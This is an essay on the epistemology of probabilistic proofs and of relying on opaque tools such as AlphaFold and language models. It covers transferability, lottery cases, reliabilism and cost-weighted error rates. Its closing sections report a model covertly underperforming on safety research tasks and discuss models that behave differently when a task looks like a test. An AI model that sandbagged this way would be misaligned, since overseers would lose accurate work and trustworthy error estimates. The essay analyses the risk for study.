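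The Miller–Rabin primality test is the strongest example in support of the first premise. A composite number has at most a $2^{-100}$ chance of passing 50 rounds. Cryptographers act on such results every day, but mathematicians don't accept them as proofs. Philosophers call this kind of evidence a *probabilistic proof* because it comes from a randomized procedure with a known limit on its error.

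Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason, meaning one connected with finding out what is true, for refusing to accept probabilistic proofs. In *More on Probabilistic Proofs* (1998), he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish such results.

Long proofs often don't give the certainty expected of a proof. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) grants Fallis this point and gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages and almost certainly contained some invalid steps. (Axiom Math found errors, most of them minor, when it produced its Lean proof in 2026.) Fallis also pointed out that the Miller–Rabin test is more reliable than some deductive methods, such as trial division, because someone who divides a number by thousands of candidates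 can easily make a mistake.

A more careful reply is that a proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody has made a mistake, whereas a randomized test can mislead people who do everything right. However, published proofs often leave out steps. Kurt Gödel's published argument for his second incompleteness theorem relied on a claim that he had not fully proved. Mathematicians accepted the theorem even though decades passed before anyone published a complete proof.

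### Convincing a reader who doesn't trust the author

Easwaran accepts all of Fallis's examples but points out that probabilistic proofs, unlike ordinary ones, lack *transferability*. A proof is transferable if an expert can be convinced by its steps alone, without trusting whoever produced it.

Suppose a dishonest author wants readers to believe that 221 is prime. The author publishes the Miller–Rabin calculations for the bases 21, 47, 174 and 200, and 221 passes all four times. Every calculation is correct, and a composite number would pass with four random bases at most once in 256 times. But the author chose these bases because they are the only ones between 2 and 219 that 221 passes. Readers who check the arithmetic still can't tell whether the bases were chosen at random.

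Mathematicians could try to prevent this by agreeing on a fixed list of bases, perhaps taken from the digits of π. Easwaran replies that an author could then search for a composite number that passes with those bases. Albrecht and colleagues later found such a number for a software library that used a fixed list.

In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (2009), the computer scientist Jeffrey Jackson offers a simpler solution, which is to let readers pick their own random bases. Jackson notes that readers of ordinary proofs also do some of the work themselves. If a proof mentions that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and compare 39 with 40, while another compares the decimals 0.300 and 0.308. Readers of a probabilistic proof can fill in the missing step by running their own trials, and the author's list of bases only records which ones the author tried.

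Easwaran had considered this reply and argued that readers who repeat the test carry out different calculations, so they gather new evidence instead of checking the author's argument. That is true, but Jackson seems right that sceptical readers can still reach the conclusion without trusting the author, which is what matters to them. Fallis replied in 2011 that mathematicians' shared goals do matter, but that transferability doesn't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Easwaran leaves open whether mathematicians ought to insist on transferability, since other sciences publish experiments that readers can repeat but can't verify just by reading.

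In *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, Hamami proposes that proofs have a different advantage. Proofs and randomized tests can be equally reliable at a given moment, but mathematicians can find and repair the mistakes in a proof until it is correct, and a correct proof guarantees its conclusion. Extra rounds of a randomized test can expose a composite number that passed earlier by bad luck, but they never guarantee that a number is prime.

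Transferability matters for language models because a chatbot's bare statement that a theorem is true gives the reader no steps to examine. A machine-checked proof can convince people who don't trust the model that wrote it, although Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case because readers still rely on a machine.

### Whether anyone knows that a lottery ticket will lose

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, argues that a probabilistic proof can't give knowledge. Suppose Ruth tests a large number with 50 random bases and it passes every time.

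1. Assume that Ruth now knows the number is prime.
2. She also knows that a prime number has no witnesses, the bases that expose a number as composite.
3. She can therefore deduce that any particular base she hasn't tried is not a witness. If she knows the number is prime, she knows this too.
4. But an untried base is like a lottery ticket before the draw. Ruth's only reason to think it won't expose the number is that the odds are against it.

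Most philosophers deny that people can know a lottery ticket will lose just from the odds. If ticket holders knew this, they would say so flatly and throw the ticket away, but few do either. The philosopher Keith DeRose showed that the same judgment applies even when no ticket has to win. In his example, a billionaire gives out a million numbered tickets and draws the winning number from 100 million possible numbers. The chance that nobody wins is 99%, but a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that their own ticket has lost.

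Easwaran had pointed out that somebody who thinks only about the odds will believe that a ticket is a loser whether or not it is, while the result of a primality test depends on whether the number is prime. Hamami agrees that this makes the test better evidence, but replies that it doesn't help with the untried bases, because if one of them were a witness, Ruth would still believe that it wasn't.

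The same argument may also rule out knowledge from exact tests. As Brent noted, a hardware error can spoil a long computation. If Ruth knows that a number is prime because a computer ran an exact test, she can deduce that no hardware fault spoiled the result, but her only evidence for that may be that such faults are rare. Hamami mentions a theory by Martin Smith that could separate exact tests from those that draw bases at random. A hardware fault would call for an explanation, but an unlucky draw of bases, like a winning ticket, would not. On this theory, knowledge depends on whether an error would be abnormal and not just on how rare it is, so a person may know one thing without knowing another that is more probable.

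### Acting without knowing

Hamami's argument concerns knowledge, and Hamami adds that it may still be rational to accept a number as prime after a probabilistic proof. In the same way, a lottery ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose but would be foolish to borrow money against the prize. It is also sensible to keep the ticket until the draw, since this costs nothing and there is a small chance of a large gain.

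The acceptable chance of error depends on the gains and losses, as with a radiologist's cut-off. If a correct answer saves $10 and a wrong one costs $990, acting on the answer is better on average than doing nothing only when the chance of error is below 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the user knows that this particular answer is correct.

The user does need to know something about the chance of error. Hamami accepts that Ruth can know her number is very probably prime, and that knowledge is enough for her to decide whether to use it in a key. Easwaran also recommends saying that such a number "is probably a prime". Easwaran contrasts this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believed it because nobody had found a counterexample, but they had no agreed way to measure how strong that evidence was.

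Passing on a fallible tool's output to other people is different from acting on it. A lawyer who cites a case vouches that it exists, and the court won't accept the excuse that the citation had a 99% chance of being real. People who pass on such output should therefore check it first or state its chance of error. With that restriction, the first premise seems right.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

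The second premise requires people to know how often a language model is wrong, even though nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind an answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know every step that affects whether its result is correct.

*Reliabilism* is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can have good eyesight, for example, and form justified beliefs by looking at things without knowing how eyes work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result *computational reliabilism*. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

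- Verification and validation: researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis: they change the assumptions or the method and see whether the result survives.
- A history of successes and failures with similar simulations.
- Expert knowledge of the subject and of the methods.

A single source of evidence, such as a good record, is not enough to show that a tool is reliable. Physicists simulating magnets used a random number generator with a good record, and Ferrenberg found its fault only by comparing a result with an exact answer. The approach of relying on several sources was first applied to simulations, and Durán has since extended it to algorithms in general.

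For many machine-learned models, most of the evidence that they are reliable is past success on test questions. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls reliance on past success alone "brute inductive" and argues that it can't justify trust. One reason is that several models can do equally well on the same test and then behave very differently in use. For example, a well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. That classifier and one that relied on the animals' appearance would both do well on test photographs in which the wolves stand in snow and the huskies don't, but they would give different answers for a husky in snow.

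Duede's other reason is that real life contains many unusual cases. Suppose 2% of a company's customer questions are odd, each in its own way. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and the next odd question might not resemble any of those six. Scientists can judge a thermometer partly from the physics of how it works, but they can't inspect a neural network that way to see where it will fail.

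Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but that the justification must come from something besides the models' record. The worry about relying on a record is strongest when people test a model on one set of cases and use it on another. It is weaker when they regularly check a random sample of the cases they use it for, since the sample includes unusual questions in roughly the proportion they arise. But the average error rate from that sample doesn't give them a reason to trust the model on a new kind of question.

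### How AlphaFold's users know where to be careful

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that scientists do have more than a track record to justify relying on these tools. The main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 3, introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins join with other molecules. Like the weather model GenCast, it starts from random noise and refines it in steps. Its developers warned that this approach can produce plausible-looking structure in parts of a molecule that have no fixed shape.

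Only some of these errors are dangerous. Rathkopf calls an error a *corrosive hallucination* if it changes the conclusions people draw, nobody introduced it deliberately as a useful simplification, and nobody has a method for telling where it is likely to occur. Scientists can therefore make hallucinations much less harmful without eliminating them, if they can tell which outputs to doubt.

The first of two ways Rathkopf describes of doing this is to build scientific theory into the training. A training program can penalise structures in which atoms overlap or bonds have impossible lengths, so the model learns to avoid them. The evidence for these rules comes largely from outside the training examples, so it is more than a record of past success. Josh Abramson and colleagues, who introduced AlphaFold 3, reported that it no longer needed such penalties, so they may be less essential than Rathkopf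 suggests. But its training data still came from a carefully curated archive of structures that scientists had worked out by experiment.

The other method is to screen the output for likely errors. AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score called *pLDDT*. Rathkopf's main text describes the score as agreement between several predictions, but a footnote describes it more accurately. During training, part of the network learns from experimentally known structures to predict how far off the predicted distances between atoms will be. The program can then estimate its error on a new protein without knowing the true structure.

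If a biologist wants to design a drug that fits into a pocket on a protein's surface, the predicted shape is a reasonable starting point when the pocket has a high score. When the score is low, the biologist should determine the shape by experiment first. Parts of the protein with no fixed shape usually get low scores, and the program draws them as loose strands that look unlike the compact structure around them.

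A program that predicts shapes wrongly could also estimate its errors wrongly. Rathkopf replies that high scores have matched later experiments very consistently, so the score is useful even though nobody can explain exactly how the network produces it. This argument still relies on past success, but it is more informative because the record includes how well the program separates its good predictions from its bad ones.

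Duede suggests that such models only propose ideas and that later experiments justify them. Rathkopf objects that people reasonably act before any experiment, as skiers do when they use a forecast to choose where to ski that day. *Of opaque oracles* likewise uses the previous version, AlphaFold 2, to argue that depending on opaque AI in science poses no new problem for social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge.

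### From proteins to text

AlphaFold only predicts molecular structures, and researchers can compare its predictions with measured ones. Language models respond to almost any question, after training on text that Rathkopf calls vast, varied and poorly organised. Rathkopf thinks this kind of error screening is easier to build around specialised models, but doesn't claim that only they can be reliable.

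Some written tasks are suitable for the same treatment. Suppose a company uses a language model to copy the items, the tax and the total from 10,000 invoices:

1. An ordinary program adds up the items and the tax and compares the sum with the total. It rejects 600 invoices where they don't match, and a clerk handles those.
2. The clerk also checks a random 300 of the 9,400 accepted invoices and finds no mistakes, so the error rate among them is probably below 1%.
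3. A wrong invoice costs the company $20 on average, so the expected loss is below 20 cents per accepted invoice. Checking each one by hand would cost $1.

Here the rules of arithmetic catch some errors, roughly as the laws of chemistry do for proteins, and the random sample measures how many errors they miss. The company knows the chance of error well enough, and that chance is small enough for the stakes, so the second premise is true of at least some workflows. The company would have to repeat the sample if it changed the model or started to receive a different kind of invoice.

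Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit is much harder to screen, because no simple rule identifies bad advice and the outcome may never show whether it was good. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a *reliance certificate* for such cases, which grades a recommendation by whether the model's preference survives a series of tests. The grade applies only to that model and that version of the tests. A certificate could show the client that a recommendation is unstable, but stable advice can still be bad, so the grade doesn't measure how likely the advice is to be wrong.

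Users also cannot easily judge chatbots the way they judge other sources. In *On Trusting Chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

### Reliable but unsafe

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is usually accurate but argues that trusting it can't give knowledge, because it is an *unsafe* source. An outcome is safe in this sense if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone dangling from a penthouse balcony may have a good grip and survive, but their survival isn't safe, because they could easily have fallen.

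Pritchard uses the lottery again. Someone who concludes from the odds that their ticket has lost is very probably right, but would have been wrong if a few balls had landed differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper can know that the ticket lost, because the paper takes care to print the right numbers. Pritchard thinks a chatbot resembles the person relying on the odds. Its training makes its answers usually accurate, but nothing in the process depends on accuracy, so it could easily have produced a falsehood instead.

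Pritchard also argues that the trust people place in a person doesn't suit a chatbot. That kind of trust requires an informant who believes what they say, and in Pritchard's view generative AI doesn't understand its own sentences, let alone believe them.

One of Pritchard's examples is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. Nobody should trust it, but the 1% chance of death is enough to explain why. A better test is a parachute that nearly fails every time but fails only once in a billion jumps. People would be suspicious of it, because near misses usually mean the failure rate is higher than the maker claims. If they knew the rate was right, they would have no good reason to prefer a parachute that opens smoothly but fails once in a million jumps. So near misses seem to matter to a jumper mainly as evidence about the chance of failure.

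Pritchard's other parachute example also suggests a reply about knowledge. Skydivers carry a reserve so that one failure doesn't kill them, and the pair of parachutes is safe even if neither would be safe alone. In the same way, a workflow that catches a model's false answers might be a safe source even if the model isn't. Pritchard comes close to accepting this, allowing that people can gain knowledge with generative AI if they check its output or have independent support for it.

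How easily a model could have been wrong also depends on the question. All 1,000 texts that Thinking Machines generated about Richard Feynman gave a correct birthplace, but DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time Kalai and colleagues asked it for Kalai's birthday. Counting both as cases of "trusting generative AI" hides this difference. Pritchard could reply that users often can't tell which kind of question they have asked, so their only reason to believe an answer is that the chatbot gave it. That reply is convincing for someone who accepts whatever a chatbot writes, but much less so for someone who asks only the kinds of question on which they have measured the model's errors.

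### Errors that are not chance events

An error rate can be accurate and still mislead people about risk if the errors don't occur by chance. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996, about 37 seconds after launch. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts that its guidance program came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The program would have failed on every flight with that trajectory, so its perfect record on Ariane 4 could not be used to estimate the risk on Ariane 5.

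Humphreys argued that if a face-recognition program with an excellent record wrongly places one innocent person at a crime scene, people may have to stop regarding it as reliable, even though its error rate has hardly changed. Durán defends reliabilism by treating such an error as a sign that some of the evidence for the program's reliability was wrong, inadequate or missing. This seems better than a rule that one terrible error always disqualifies a tool, which would also rule out most medical tests. But an unexpected kind of error is a good reason to reconsider the estimate of harm.

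A language model's errors may also follow from its *dispositions*, which are tendencies acquired in training to respond in particular ways to particular kinds of task. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety tasks without indicating this in its output. Such behaviour violates several assumptions behind an ordinary error rate.

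One assumption is that test tasks and real tasks are alike in every way that affects errors. Two coding tasks can be equally difficult, but if the model does worse when the code is for a certain purpose, we can learn little about one task from a test on the other. The error rate could also change if the model behaved differently when a task looked like a test.

Another assumption, that errors are independent, fails when the errors come from a disposition, which affects every task of the relevant kind. Asking the same model again may only repeat the errors, and a second model with similar training might have the same disposition.

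People also tend to assume that errors are no more common where they do the most damage. Suppose a model handles 10,000 tasks and gets 100 wrong. An error costs $10 on any of the 9,900 routine tasks and $10,000 on any of the 100 critical ones.

| | Errors spread by chance | Errors only on critical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks wrong | 99 | 0 |
| Critical tasks wrong | 1 | 100 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
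| Total cost | $10,990 | $1,000,000 |

The error rate is 1% in both columns, but the cost is about 91 times higher in the second. A random sample of 300 tasks would contain only about three critical ones, so the company should sample critical tasks separately, under the same conditions as real work. Separate sampling helps only if the company already knows which features of a task affect the model's behaviour.

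A good checker, such as Lean's kernel, avoids much of this problem because it rejects an invalid step whether the step came from bad luck or a tendency to cut corners. But no such checker can detect that a model has left out a useful experiment or abandoned a promising idea too early. People have to judge the quality of that kind of work themselves, or compare the work with what the model produces when the same task appears to serve a different purpose.
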